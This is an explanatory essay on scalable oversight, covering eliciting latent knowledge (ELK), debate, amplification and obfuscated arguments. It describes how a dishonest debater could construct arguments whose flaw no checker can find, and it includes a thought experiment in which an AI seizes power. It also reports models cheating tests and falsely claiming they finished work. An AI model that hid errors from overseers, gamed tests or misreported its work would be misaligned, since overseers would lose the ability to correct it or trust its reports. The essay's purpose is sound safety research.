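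Many of these action sequences are too complicated for people to follow. One might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, and the predicted video would still look fine. But the predictor could hardly foresee what the camera would show after the tampering unless it represented the tampering somewhere in its computation. Christiano and colleagues say that in this sense the predictor knows about it. The owners could install more cameras, but they would then be competing with their own security system, and might lose if it became sophisticated enough.

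Alternatively, developers can attach an extra output, called a reporter, to the predictor. The reporter uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" Developers train it on simple cases in which people are sure what happened, but at least two quite different reporters would answer perfectly in those cases.

One of them, which Christiano and colleagues call the direct translator, converts the predictor's representation of the world into human concepts. If the predictor represents what is at each point in space, the direct translator finds the points occupied by the diamond and checks whether they lie inside the vault. The other reporter, the human simulator, answers with what a person who watched the video would believe. When a thief replaces the diamond with a perfect fake, the direct translator answers "no" and the human simulator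 answers "yes".

Training can't separate the direct translator from the human simulator as long as people understand every training case. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's numbers bit by bit to reduce its errors, might arrive at either. If the people labelling the cases make mistakes, training favours the human simulator, because it reproduces those mistakes and the direct translator doesn't.

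ARC limited the problem to clear failures. A reporter fails only if it understands the question, its answer is plainly wrong, and the model has the knowledge to answer correctly. ARC set aside disputable cases, such as whether a thief who replaces a diamond atom by atom over many years has removed it. The fake diamond example is enough to show that training on easy questions may not produce honest answers to hard ones.

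### Debate and amplification at their best

ARC tested training methods on paper, as a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes one, and the breaker describes a situation in which it would produce a dishonest reporter. The situation can be unlikely as long as it is coherent. Christiano and colleagues chose this standard because they feared methods that work on human-level systems could break down soon afterwards, with little warning.

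One proposal is to have a person operate the vault, try to fool the people watching, and then label what happened. This rules out a reporter that imitates a careless observer. But a reporter could imitate a tireless one who checks for each of the hundred software weaknesses a person might have exploited. That reporter would pass every test but still miss a theft that relied on a physical principle unknown to people.

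Debate and amplification could be used to teach people such principles. AI assistants trained by these methods would do research and explain the results, and the better-informed people would label harder cases. Christiano and colleagues assumed for the sake of argument that the methods work, so that the assistants describe what they find as honestly and as well as they can. They still found a counterexample, because gradient descent may learn some kinds of knowledge with far fewer resources than research needs to explain them. For example, training a more powerful successor to AlphaFold might take far fewer resources than training a model that can explain why a particular protein folds as it does.

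ARC wanted a solution that needs only slightly more computation than training the system without safeguards, because some developers will skip safeguards that need much more. Within that limit, the SmartVault's predictor could contain knowledge that the assistants never manage to teach. A reporter that simulates the best-informed people possible within the limit would then look honest throughout training but miss a theft that relies on knowledge those people lack.

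This counterexample holds even if debate works as well as its designers hoped, with no obfuscated arguments. The AI could still know things that people cannot learn from debate, so a protocol that solved obfuscation would not by itself remove the need for ELK. Obfuscation widens this gap by reducing what debate can teach people.

Christiano and colleagues then tried imitative generalisation, which searches for the most useful change to people's model of the world that can be found within the same budget. They also mentioned a form of debate that could serve this purpose, in which debaters propose whole models of the world and the judge tests them against the training data. This would be an unusual form of debate because each move would be about as large as the debater itself.

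The best model of the world may not include familiar things. A person who adopts it might predict the camera's output perfectly by following the motion of atoms, or something much stranger, without knowing which parts of the calculation correspond to a diamond. That person couldn't say whether the diamond is safe. Christiano and colleagues call this an ontology mismatch. So the method that Barnes hoped would complete debate also faces the ELK problem.

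### What the argument establishes

Debate can work without ELK. Doubly-efficient debate, for example, doesn't require anyone to know what either model represents internally. Barnes suggested in 2025 that debate could go further, and hoped for a protocol that distinguishes debates that follow the structure of the debaters' own understanding from debates that don't. In the proof of a primality test, the debaters' mathematical concepts let them see quickly whether a proposed lemma is correct, but they have no similar concepts for identifying which range contains a factor of RSA-2048. A protocol that distinguished these cases could let a judge trust some arguments that are large and fragile in human terms.

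Such a protocol would supply the restricted class of arguments that Barnes and Christiano proposed as an alternative in 2020. Within that class, the obfuscated arguments problem would no longer imply that oversight depends on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). Barnes did not claim that anyone had the protocol, and she said it "wouldn't get us to full ELK", because models may know things for which they have no human-understandable argument.

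ELK would replace some debates, but the claim that it would make debate unnecessary is also too strong. Both debaters in the RSA example know that the number has prime factors. An honest reporter would say so, and nobody would have to find the flaw in the opposing argument. But the reporter couldn't say which step of that argument was false, because ELK gives access only to what a model already represents. When an answer requires long new reasoning, someone still has to do the reasoning and someone has to check it.

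ARC's own plan combined the two, using ELK to supply plain facts and amplification to help people use them. Christiano and colleagues imagined an AI system, Cakey, that becomes extremely capable by learning to bake cakes and eventually seizes power to secure high ratings for them. They hoped to capture its skills without building it. People assisted by amplification would search for instructions that let them bake as well as Cakey, and a solution to ELK would connect the resulting model of the world to things people care about, such as whether anyone is being harmed. The assisted people would then score possible futures, and their scores would be used to train a safer system.

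The best-supported conclusion is that ELK is the problem that remains even if debate succeeds. The 2021 report supports this directly by assuming that debate succeeds and describing what people would still not know. But a worst-case counterexample shows only that debate can leave some of a model's latent knowledge unrevealed. It doesn't show how much of real models' latent knowledge would stay unrevealed, or whether that part would include the facts that make plans dangerous.

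Someone could accept this conclusion and still rely on debate for a time. Christiano and colleagues described optimists who expect ELK to become a serious problem only with superintelligent systems. On this view, debate and similar methods can supervise weaker systems, which then help solve the rest of the problem. Other optimists expect ELK to be easy in practice, because models trained to answer simple questions honestly will also answer hard ones honestly. Both views are consistent with all the premises about obfuscated arguments.

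### What a reduction to ELK would cost

Replacing debate's problem with ELK would be worthwhile if ELK were close to solved, but ARC's early results were discouraging in the worst case. The two kinds of reporter can give identical answers in training, so Christiano and colleagues looked for another difference between them that training could reward.

They first considered penalising complex reporters. A human simulator has to contain a model of a person, whereas a direct translator needs only a kind of dictionary between the predictor's concepts and ours. But the dictionary grows with the predictor, while the model of a person stays the same size, so with a large enough predictor the penalty favours the human simulator. A similar objection applies to penalising computing time, though they thought it might be possible to overcome.

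Another idea was to penalise reporters that rely on the late stages of the predictor's computation, because the predictor should compute the theft of the diamond before it computes what the camera will show. The breaker's counterexample is a thief who rigs the camera perfectly before stealing the diamond. Once the camera is rigged, people will believe the diamond is safe whatever happens next, so a dishonest reporter can answer before the theft has happened.

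Checking for consistency between cases looked more promising. Suppose two break-ins are almost identical, but a torn screen reveals the thief in one of them. A reporter that describes tampering only where the screen is torn is probably simulating a human observer. A dishonest reporter could learn to keep its answers consistent, but Christiano and colleagues did not consider that objection conclusive. They thought some check of this kind might make honesty a much easier strategy than dishonesty.

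ARC then invited outside proposals in *Prizes for ELK proposals*, which described ELK as "currently unsolved in the worst case". ARC's *ELK prize results* includes a proposal to reward reporters whose answers are harder to predict. When a diamond looks real, the direct translator answers "yes" or "no" depending on whether it is, while the human simulator always answers "yes", so the reward should favour honesty. But a dishonest reporter can use the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers to pick any story that fits the video, which varies its answers without making them true more often.

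Reading knowledge directly from the network doesn't avoid the difficulty. If a single neuron tracked whether the diamond was in the room, researchers could check that neuron. But in the hard cases, a human concept corresponds to a very complicated function of the network's internal state, and many interpretations seem to fit. Researchers then need a rule for choosing the right one, and Christiano and colleagues pointed out that a complete rule would itself be a plausible solution to ELK.

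If oversight depends on a worst-case solution to ELK, it depends on something that may not exist. In 2021, Christiano put the chance that such a solution exists at perhaps 50%, and the chance of major progress within a year at 25%. Those estimates and the prize entries that soon followed are old, so neither shows how well newer methods work. In June 2025, though, Barnes still described full ELK as beyond the reach of an improved debate protocol.

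The burden would be much smaller if honesty generalises by default. In the same 2025 discussion, Jacob Pfau, who works on debate with Irving, argued that experience with current models already gives strong reason to expect them to "generalise usably from verifiable domains to looser questions". He saw the practical question as how much it takes to make this more reliable by training with debate. Usable answers are encouraging, but people can't use them to tell a direct translator from a human simulator, because both give good answers wherever people can check.

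## The case that every oversight method has the same problem

Giving up debate for another method would help only if the other method could handle the arguments that defeat debate. Brown-Cohen and Irving wrote in 2025 that recursive proposals for oversight, iterated amplification among them, had so far suffered from the same problem. The claim can go further and cover any supervisor who has to be shown an error before acting on it:

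1. Supervisors need help only with outputs that they can't assess as a whole.
2. They therefore rely on someone pointing to a part that is wrong in a way they can recognise.
3. For some outputs, the best available systems can tell that something is wrong but can't find the faulty part at a feasible cost.
4. A supervisor who insists on seeing the error will approve these outputs. One who rejects outputs on suspicion alone will also reject correct outputs that attract the same suspicion.

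None of these premises mentions two debaters, or requires anyone to be dishonest.

Brown-Cohen and Irving use the example of a pull request, a proposed change to a program that a colleague reviews before it is merged. The author has put all the logic for some task into one giant Python function. The reviewer can be fairly sure the function contains bugs without knowing where they are, and the author probably doesn't know either. If each line independently has a 1 in 500 chance of containing a bug, a 2,000-line function has about a 98% chance of containing at least one.

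Software reviewers remedy this by sending the request back and asking for small functions with tests. That works because a competent author can write a tidier version. The problem is serious when no tidier version exists, or when the supervisor can't tell whether one does.

### The counterpart in each method

In iterated amplification, a person asks copies of a model subquestions. In the comments under Barnes and Christiano's 2020 post, Barnes said that the counterpart of an obfuscated argument is a decomposition that includes questions the model can't answer. A person checking whether RSA-2048 has prime factors might ask one copy about factors below X and another about factors above it. Neither copy can find a factor, so both may answer "no", and the person concludes that there are none. More careful copies would each answer "50%", but the person couldn't tell from those two answers that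 at least one of the ranges must contain a factor.

Barnes added that people can't always tell such a tree from one with a good decomposition and a correct answer without unpacking all of it. If they accept a wrong answer, the next model learns to imitate it, and later rounds build on the mistake. Barnes planned a longer post on the subject, but a reader who later looked for it could not find one.

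*Confirmation bias* (2025) describes recursive reward modelling as using models that predict human preferences to give feedback to other models, so that each generation of reward models helps to train more capable systems. The counterpart of an obfuscated argument here is an output that looks good in every respect the helpers can assess. One helper might compare the giant function with its specification, another might look for security holes, and a third might review the tests. Each could have no definite fault to report, even if all of them estimate that the function probably has a bug. A person who combines their reports will rate the function highly, and the next reward model will learn from that rating.

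In single-model critique, a critic model lists flaws in an output and a person reads the list. This resembles the opening of a debate, but the author doesn't reply. For the giant function, the critic may only be able to say that it is probably buggy. If developers reward only flaws that people can confirm, the critic has no reason to mention its suspicion, but if they also reward vague warnings, it can issue one about everything.

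When people grade outputs directly, errors can survive even if the model could easily point them out. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) explain that training on human approval concentrates a model's mistakes among those reviewers are least likely to catch. Models also make mistakes that people rarely make, so reviewers don't expect them. The paper's example is a research agent that tests whether another model is scheming and names a file `scheming_test.py`, which could reveal to that model that it is being tested.

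Grading by a model is different, because a model can score an output without pointing to an error. A grader that has learned that RSA-2048 is composite can mark the answer "no prime factors" as wrong and ignore the argument for it. So an obfuscated argument doesn't stop a knowledgeable and honest grader from scoring correctly. But people have to trust its scores on questions they can't check, which is the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) again.

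In process supervision, raters or a model trained on their ratings score every step of a solution. *The Oversight Game* (2025) cites work by Lightman and colleagues in which this significantly outperformed feedback on final answers in mathematical reasoning. Nobody has to choose which steps to check, so the problem of finding the false step disappears if the steps are small and the raters accurate. The equivalent of an obfuscated argument is a solution whose false step looks as good to the rater as the true ones. This is likely in a long solution even if the error rate is low, and a model can also put too much into one step, as a programmer can with a giant function. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) notes that the results in mathematics favour process supervision when steps have answers that can be verified locally, and that open-ended work by AI agents often lacks such steps.

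### One large computation and the shortcuts through it

A reader of Brown-Cohen and Irving's post asked what would happen if judges had a systematic bias, such as always rating claims with negative sentiment as improbable. In reply, Irving described debate and amplification as two ways of speeding up one large computation, in which people would follow every branch of the argument tree and combine the answers. That computation is too large to carry out, so debate lets the debaters choose one path through the tree, while amplification trains models to predict what whole branches would yield.

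Irving divided the safety of such methods into two questions. Would the full computation give safe answers, even if something disturbed it slightly? And does training with the shortcut produce the answers that the full computation, or a slightly disturbed version of it, would give?

The obfuscated arguments problem concerns whether a shortcut can stand in for the full computation. In the full computation, people would reach every leaf, including the false one, and the argument would fail. The shortcut relies on the model's own shorter computation, which *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes as a guide to the long version that people can judge. When an argument is obfuscated, that guide doesn't help the debaters find the false leaf. Amplification has the same weakness because its models must predict the results of branches they don't understand.

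Biased judges are a defect of the full computation, since people who followed every branch would only make the same mistake more often. Irving developed this point in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, which separates a procedure for consulting people from the protocol that avoids most of the work of running it. The procedure itself has to handle people's errors. One proposal is to let the critic overrule the human answers to a small fraction of questions. If both debaters had unlimited computing power, the defender could then win only with an argument that holds even if the answers to any such fraction are wrong.

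It is hard to decide which questions the fraction refers to. Even if people are wrong about only 1% of the questions they normally meet, trained debaters might steer towards those questions, so that the judge is wrong about most of the questions that come up in debates.

Bowkis and colleagues raise two more difficulties that following every branch would not remove. Some subquestions remain hard to judge, such as how much we can learn from an experiment on one model about whether its successor will scheme. People also have to combine uncertain answers that depend on one another. Suppose ten papers each favour the conclusion that a new model is safe by two to one. If they are independent, together they favour it by 1,024 to one. If they all rest on the same doubtful assumption, so that they are all right or all wrong, together they still favour it by only two to one. Bowkis and colleagues say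 that existing protocols, including debate, amplification and recursive reward modelling, don't deal with this satisfactorily.

These failures need different remedies. A protocol that prevented obfuscation would not correct biased judges or overconfidence in combining evidence, and better judges would still depend on debaters who can't find the flaw in an argument.

### How far the claim extends

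In their paper on prover-estimator debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues attribute the weakness to "many recursive approaches", not to all oversight methods. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest formal support for a broad version of the claim. In its model, the debaters and the judge have black-box access to human judgement, meaning they can learn what a person would decide about a claim only by asking. Li, Xun and colleagues prove a lower bound on how many such questions any protocol needs to have a reasonable chance of finding a false subclaim.

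The bound on the number of questions grows as ρᵈ, where d is the number of levels in the argument tree and ρ measures how easily errors in the subclaims could overturn the claim above them. If every claim needs all 99 of its subclaims to be true, ρ is 99, and three levels require on the order of 970,000 questions, which is about the number of leaves. No choice of rules does much better than searching the whole tree for conjunctive arguments like this. If a majority of the 99 is enough and two thirds are said to be true, ρ is about 4, and three levels require around 64 questions. The bound should also apply to a lone critic who has to find a false subclaim by asking about claims one at a time.

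Real models may do better than the bound because they don't treat human judgement as a black box. A mathematician can often tell that a lemma is wrong from its similarity to others, without checking each consequence. Li and colleagues conclude that extending debate to more problems requires relaxing the black-box assumption. The theorem therefore rules out solutions that rely on procedure alone, but not methods that use a model's internal representations or regularities in what people judge to be true.

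Research on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) aims to build a reporter that accurately reports what a model knows. Such a reporter would avoid the problem, because nobody would have to find the faulty step in an argument. Interpretability could work with even less, such as a reliable internal sign that the model making an argument represents its conclusion as false. But people would have to trust either method on cases they can't check, and neither helps when the model doesn't know that the conclusion is false.

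Formal proof also avoids the problem, but it requires stating the question formally and writing out the whole proof. Doubly-efficient debate has a similar requirement in less formal subjects. For a pull request, Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that the author would have to document how and why every piece of the code works, thoroughly enough to answer any plausible criticism in advance.

Developers could also train a model on tasks that people can grade and rely on its performance carrying over to harder ones. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of training a model to predict the results of existing honesty tests, in the hope that it will then design good new ones. Nobody has to find errors in the new tests during training, but without a way to grade those tests, developers can't measure whether the skill has carried over. They would need either a theory that predicts how models generalise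 or a better way to evaluate the hard task, and debate is one candidate for evaluating it.

Oversight methods share the same problem if they leave most of the work unchecked and rely on someone to find the error. The alternatives have serious but different problems. A dishonest reporter and an obfuscated argument can cause failures on different questions, so it is worth using both debate and a method that relies on a reporter.

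### An opponent with something to gain

Debate might still be worse off than its alternatives because it rewards a model for winning with an argument that nobody can untangle. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that obfuscation emerged naturally in the human experiments, and they think training is likely to produce it in some settings. In amplification, by contrast, no participant gains from a bad decomposition. Barnes drew a similar contrast in her interview with Filan. She said that if there is a problem with false arguments that people find convincing, debate will have it, while amplification might be lucky and avoid it.

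This is a disadvantage compared with amplification that relies only on imitation. It matters much less compared with direct grading, because rewarding approval also rewards errors that the graders miss. Bowkis and colleagues cite the developers' own evaluations on impossible coding tasks, in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. Models evidently misrepresent their work even without an opponent, though these examples are not obfuscated arguments and errors of this kind are often easy to catch.

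The critic also helps because training rewards it for objecting. When another commenter asked about a flaw that only the author can locate, Irving replied that the two debaters should be similar, and that the critic should be able to see the author's reasoning or context. The author then shouldn't be able to hide anything from the critic. If someone has planted a backdoor in the giant function, the critic should know where it is, whereas a human grader working alone could miss it. Irving acknowledged that this protection fails if the author is a stronger or very different model.

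In debate, a critic who can't find the flaw in an argument can still tell the judge that there may be one, whereas in amplification a bad decomposition can pass without anyone raising a doubt. Barnes said in 2025 that she had never denied that a judge could block false conclusions by rejecting every argument that might be obfuscated. For her, the problem had always been how to keep the honest arguments that such a judge would also reject.

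Barnes told Filan that debate first interested her because it seemed to capture the best people could expect from oversight. She thought that if people don't favour the truth even slightly when two equally matched systems argue over it, the outlook is poor in general. But obfuscation gives one debater a harder task even when both are equally able, because adding subclaims is much easier than searching them for a flaw.

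There is little experimental evidence for ranking the methods. Engels and colleagues (2025) tested four oversight games: debate, the party game Mafia, a search for backdoors in code, and wargames. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports that debate had the highest success rate at a fixed gap in Elo, a rating of relative skill, but that success fell in all four games as the overseen system grew stronger. This comparison is based on differences in ability, but an obfuscated argument can defeat an opponent of equal ability. According to *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, it is too early to rank debate, recursive reward modelling and process supervision for agents in production.

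Obfuscation may also seem unique to debate because debate is easier to test with human participants. Barnes explained to Filan that an amplification tree with 30 nodes needs 30 people, none of whom is allowed to see the whole context, while a debate needs only two debaters and a judge. Irving wrote in 2025 that later oversight experiments, on debate or other methods, had been too underpowered to detect the problem. The lack of reported cases in other methods is therefore weak evidence that they don't have it.

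### What a shared weakness would excuse

If debate and amplification fail on the same arguments, those failures are no reason to prefer amplification, but they may be a reason not to rely on either. A developer deciding whether to release a system needs to know how often oversight will miss a dangerous flaw, even if the alternatives would miss it too. Two methods can also share a weakness but fail because of it at very different rates. Barnes and Christiano originally described obfuscation as a possible "important quantitative limitation" for both methods, which leaves open the possibility that one is affected more than the other.

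Combining methods is also less useful if they share a weakness. Suppose debate, single-model critique and recursive reward modelling each catch 90% of bad outputs. If they fail independently, one bad output in a thousand will get past all three, but if they all miss the same outputs because no available model can find the flaws, one in ten will.

Developers therefore have reason to add safeguards that don't depend on finding the flaw. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out such a plan for Google DeepMind, which uses AI-assisted oversight to train the model, then adds monitoring and access control in case the model is misaligned anyway. Obfuscation could also affect a monitor that has to interpret complicated actions, but access control can avoid the problem. If the giant function has no permission to delete customer records, a bug in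 it can't delete them, even if nobody finds the bug.

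## The case that trained debaters will not play the worst-case strategy

Most of the objections so far concern what a dishonest debater could do. To prove a protocol sound, a theorist has to consider every possible strategy, and a single one that wins with a false answer breaks the proof. But as Barnes told Filan, developers could start with a pretrained language model, which already knows a lot about the world, and train it further to win debates. Gradient descent changes a model in small steps towards whatever has been winning, so a model that mostly gives accurate answers at the start may never reach the strategy that breaks the proof.

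There are several reasons to expect that trained debaters will not use obfuscated arguments. Such arguments may be hard to construct for most false claims. Even if they are easy to construct, debaters may not learn how during training. Or they may learn honest play first because it is easier.

### What it takes to construct an obfuscated argument

Barnes and Christiano's recipe, which they followed in their physics trees, is to support the answer with subclaims that neither side can settle. Each subclaim has to be substantial enough to help support the answer and sound like something an honest debater would say.

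In the logic example, the debater defends a claim C by picking an unsettled statement B and asserting both "B implies C" and "if B implies C, then C". Whatever B is, exactly one of these is false if C is false, and both are true if C is true. If the debater splits every statement this way for d rounds, a false C therefore leads to exactly one false statement among the final 2ᵈ, or one in 1,024 when d is 10.

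A critic who can only guess at each of the ten splits reaches the false leaf once in 1,024 attempts. A critic who knows enough to choose correctly 90% of the time succeeds 35% of the time over ten rounds, and the dishonest debater needs 66 rounds to bring that down to one in 1,024. If the critic is right 99% of the time, the debater needs 690 rounds, which may be more than the rules allow. Obfuscation therefore takes much more work when the critic has even partial knowledge of the subject.

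The recipe also requires the subclaim to be true whenever the answer is right. Logic guarantees this for "B implies C", but not for B itself. If the debater asserted B and "B implies C" at every split, defending a true claim with a false B would add a false claim to a branch that had none. If each B were equally likely to be true or false, about 341 of the 1,024 leaves would be false on average after ten rounds, and a judge would find one within a few random checks.

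Physics and law have no such logical guarantee. Suppose a fraction e of the subclaims the debater uses to support true claims are false. As the tree grows, the share of false leaves approaches e/(1 + e). If e is 5%, nearly 5% of the leaves will be false, and 60 random checks will probably find one. To keep the share near one in a thousand, the debater can make only about one such mistake per thousand subclaims. This calculation assumes that the debater follows the recipe mechanically and that the judge recognises a false leaf on sight. Still, it shows that a convincing obfuscated argument requires very reliable knowledge of what would be true if the false answer were right.

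### Barnes's doubts about her own recipe

In a 2025 comment on the post by Brown-Cohen and Irving, Barnes wrote that it was "definitely plausible" that the recipe doesn't work for arbitrary propositions, given "some relatively weak assumptions about the structure of the debaters' knowledge". She didn't spell out the assumptions, but one may be that facts in most subjects are connected. In mechanics, a critic who can't settle a subclaim directly may know other things that bear on it, whereas in the logic example the debater can pick statements unrelated to one another or to anything the critic knows.

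Barnes had made a similar suggestion in 2024. An obfuscated argument has to spread a small chance of error over many leaves. This is easy with the factors of a large number, but she thought it might often be hard, and that people might be able to tell when it is. She proposed trying to construct an obfuscated argument about primality testing to see whether something prevents it.

She also thought a debater might struggle to lie without quickly contradicting itself, even in cases like Christiano's Klingon example, where the model has learned to translate from text alone. A debater that mistranslates one word has to adjust the meanings of the words around it, and those words also occur in other passages. Cross-examination would let the opponent ask about those passages.

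The evidence from people points the other way. Barnes and Christiano reported in 2020 that, as far as they could tell, they could construct obfuscated arguments for every physics question they were studying. They inferred that there might be fairly general dishonest strategies. A reader was surprised and wondered whether this was unique to physics. We can't tell from the dishonest trees they published, because all of them are about physics.

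How much the judge knows about the subject may matter as much as the subject itself. Barnes told Filan that an obfuscated argument about mechanics might strike her as "a bit fishy", because she knows that energy arguments are usually simpler, but that she would have no idea what a reasonable argument looks like in quantum physics. So the recipe's requirement that subclaims sound honest is easiest to meet where the judge knows least, which is also where people most need help from debate.

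### When more thinking time helps

Brown-Cohen replied to Barnes's 2024 suggestion by distinguishing weak obfuscated arguments from the factoring example. In a weak one, a debater has thought for a limited time and gives its best answer so far, though it may know that more work would turn up a better one. He thought this was common, because it can happen whenever someone asks for the best of something. For example, a debater might claim that its delivery route through forty cities is the shortest possible, while the opponent suspects that a shorter one exists but hasn't found it.

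In most such cases, the opponent can win if it gets more resources. Brown-Cohen suggested settling the matter by checking whether the answer changes depending on which debater gets more resources. With another hour, the opponent may find a route a few miles shorter, which is enough to refute the claim. The giant Python function is probably similar, since a reviewer who spends another day on it will find some of its bugs.

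Factoring offers no such partial progress. Someone who has searched for a factor of RSA-2048 for a thousand hours may be no closer to finding one than someone who has searched for one hour. Brown-Cohen thought that defending debate in general would require showing that a gap this wide arises only in problems with extra structure that the protocol can exploit. Nobody had shown this. His distinction still gives developers reason to expect that many obfuscated arguments they meet will be weak ones, which they can deal with by running longer debates.

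### Would training discover it?

Reinforcement learning strengthens behaviour that a model already tries at least occasionally. If a model produces a workable obfuscated argument once in a million debates, it has only about a 10% chance of producing one during a training run of 100,000 debates, and a single win would barely change the model.

A dishonest model would probably find other tactics first. Barnes and Christiano noted that obfuscation is less obviously useful in free-text debates, because a dishonest debater can already be ambiguous, draw attention away from weak points or deliberately misinterpret the opponent. These tactics are all simpler than building a tree of plausible subclaims.

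But training can build up the strategy gradually, because each step makes a lie more likely to succeed. The first step can be as ordinary as resting a case on a point the opponent can't check. Suppose an honest critic always refutes a lie that the debater states plainly. If the debater splits the lie once, using a statement that neither side can settle, the critic has to guess and fails to refute the lie half the time. A second split raises the failure rate to three quarters, and a third to seven eighths.

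Developers may also push models towards obfuscation by blocking easier tactics. In the 2019–20 experiments, nobody taught the debaters to obfuscate, and the tactic persisted after the researchers introduced rules against evasion, ambiguity and stalling. Barnes expected that people could become good at constructing such arguments with practice. A model in training would get far more practice than any person. So if a model trained under loose rules doesn't obfuscate, that may only be because easier tactics still work.

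Li and colleagues point out that AI systems trained on software engineering often learn to cheat when the training environment is even slightly misconfigured, for example by editing the tests so that they always pass. Such cheats are much easier for a model to find than an obfuscated argument, so they are weak evidence of how soon a debater would learn to obfuscate. But Li and colleagues add that some systems that learned to cheat this way later acted dishonestly and harmfully in settings unrelated to code. This weakens the argument that relies on debaters starting out mostly honest, because a model that learns a simple cheat early in training may no longer be mostly honest by the time it can learn more complicated ones.

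### Is honesty easier to learn?

If debaters can choose their answers and both give the correct one, each can expect to win about half the time. A lie is then worth telling only if it wins more than half its debates against the truth. An obfuscated lie is unlikely to do that well when the honest argument is short and clear, so training should favour honesty in those cases.

A lie does better when the honest argument is long and fragile. If the judge can't distinguish the two arguments, as Barnes and Christiano feared, each should win about half the time. Training would then favor neither, and a small advantage could determine which one the model learns. A wrong answer that matches a common misconception would have such an advantage, and the questions in the physics experiments were deliberately chosen to be ones that attentive judges often got wrong.

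If developers assign the answers instead, one debater has to defend a wrong answer whenever only one of the two answers is right. That debater can't win by being honest, so training rewards it only for getting better at supporting false answers. Developers who want to rely on honest play being easier to learn should therefore let debaters choose their own answers.

Barnes gave Filan another reason for optimism. People often can't explain why they believe something, perhaps because they discard their reasoning after using it. Debate rewards models for explaining their reasoning convincingly, so they may become better at this than people. Honest arguments would then become easier to give as training went on, though the same reward also makes models better at explaining false answers.

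Researchers can also design the rules to make honesty easier to learn. In the protocol that Li and colleagues propose, honesty is a dominant strategy, the best way to play whatever the opponent does. Earlier work on prover-estimator debate guaranteed only a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player commits to a strategy first and the other's best reply can depend on it in complicated ways. Li and colleagues say that training towards a dominant strategy is much more stable and tractable in practice. A debater doesn't have to keep adjusting as its opponent changes. But their proof covers only arguments that tolerate small errors, which excludes the long conjunctive arguments that caused the trouble in physics.

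Developers can't predict from an equilibrium where training will end up, either. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou carefully matched rewards to the theory's assumptions, then used reinforcement learning to train models in prover-estimator games and studied incentive misalignment. Optimists argue that a model may never learn a winning strategy that exists in theory, but by the same reasoning it may never learn the honest strategy in a theorem's equilibrium.

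Early training results give the optimists some support. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, from Google DeepMind, reports that debate training can reduce the reward hacking that appears when developers train a single model directly on a judge's scores. But the tasks were in mathematics, where a critic can often show exactly which step is wrong.

### Treating obfuscation as a robustness problem

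If obfuscation appears in training, developers might be able to handle it with the same techniques they use for other inputs that make models fail. Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, suggested this in January 2021, in the Alignment Newsletter's *Complex and subtly incorrect arguments as an obstacle to debate*. He called the problem challenging and wasn't sure whether to expect it in practice. He thought that "whatever techniques we use for robustness" should be able to address it, but he was very confused about how the two interact and wanted to see more work. In the comments under Barnes and Christiano's post, someone asked him how such techniques might be used but got no answer there.

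One such technique is adversarial training, in which developers create inputs that make a model fail, then train the model to handle them. People or models could write obfuscated arguments for answers known to be false, and developers could train the judge to reject them. This works only if obfuscated arguments share a feature that honest ones lack. Barnes and Christiano looked for such a feature and found no obvious one. Without it, the judge may learn to reject all long arguments, including the honest ones that debate depends on.

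Barnes mentioned a different precaution to Filan, mild optimisation, which means training the debaters less aggressively. Developers could use it if debate works well in general but fails when debaters search for the single most persuasive thing to say. Barnes was talking about arguments that exploit the judge's weaknesses, but the idea applies here too, because a debater under less pressure to win has less reason to develop an elaborate strategy. The drawback is that an honest critic also gets less training in exposing lies.

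### The condition that both debaters know the same things

Irving's defence of debate assumes that the debaters have the same heuristics, meaning the rules of thumb and learned skills they use to reach answers. He explained in the comments on the 2025 post that the prover-estimator paper represents these heuristics as a set of functions that both debaters can call. In practice, this is the condition he set in the pull-request example, where the author and critic are similar models and the critic can see the author's reasoning.

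Suppose Alice multiplies two large primes and then claims that the product is prime. She splits the possible factors into a thousand intervals and says that none of them contains a factor. Alice knows which intervals contain the factors, but Bob has no feasible way to find out, so he will usually lose. This isn't an obfuscated argument as Barnes and Christiano defined it, because one of the debaters can find the flaw. If Bob can read Alice's notes, he will see the primes and know which interval to challenge. Barnes told Filan about an even closer arrangement, in which the debaters are copies of one model and share activations, the numbers a network computes as it works. Each copy should then know what the other is planning to say.

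If Alice is a stronger model than Bob, seeing her notes may not be enough, because he may not understand them. Irving wrote that in this case developers should expect arguments that Alice can navigate and Bob can't defend against. Alice then needs only a problem that she can solve and Bob can't, which need not be as hard as factoring. If Bob chooses correctly 75% of the time at each split, he will find the flaw in a ten-round tree about 6% of the time, while Alice may know where it is. Irving said that any argument of this kind works only if developers maintain the condition that "B knows what A knows". Training a new model against an older and cheaper critic would break that condition.

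Keeping the debaters equal stops one from hiding a flaw that it knows about, but doesn't help when neither knows where the flaw is. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) predicted that more skilled debaters would produce more accurate judgements as long as their ability to refute arguments grew along with their ability to make them. Obfuscation can make refutation fall behind even in self-play, because each extra round of splitting an argument doubles the critic's search, and an equal gain in skill may not be enough to offset that.

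### What happens as models improve

If a model fails to find a winning dishonest strategy because the rules leave none, stronger models will fail too. If it fails only because it never tried the right thing, a stronger model or a longer training run may succeed. Filan said that if people in an experiment can break a set of debate rules, a capable AI system certainly can, but that it is much less clear what follows if people try and fail. Barnes agreed that this was very hard and didn't expect researchers to be able to give strong assurance, but she hoped they could at least give principled reasons why certain rules exclude whole classes of strategies.

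Her own doubt about the recipe could lead to a reason of that kind. If someone proved that connected knowledge makes obfuscated arguments impossible to construct in a given subject, the result would also hold for stronger models whose knowledge was connected in the same way. The claims that training won't discover obfuscation, or will find honesty first, can't be extended to stronger models as easily, because they are predictions about particular models and training methods. Developers would have to test them again whenever either changed.

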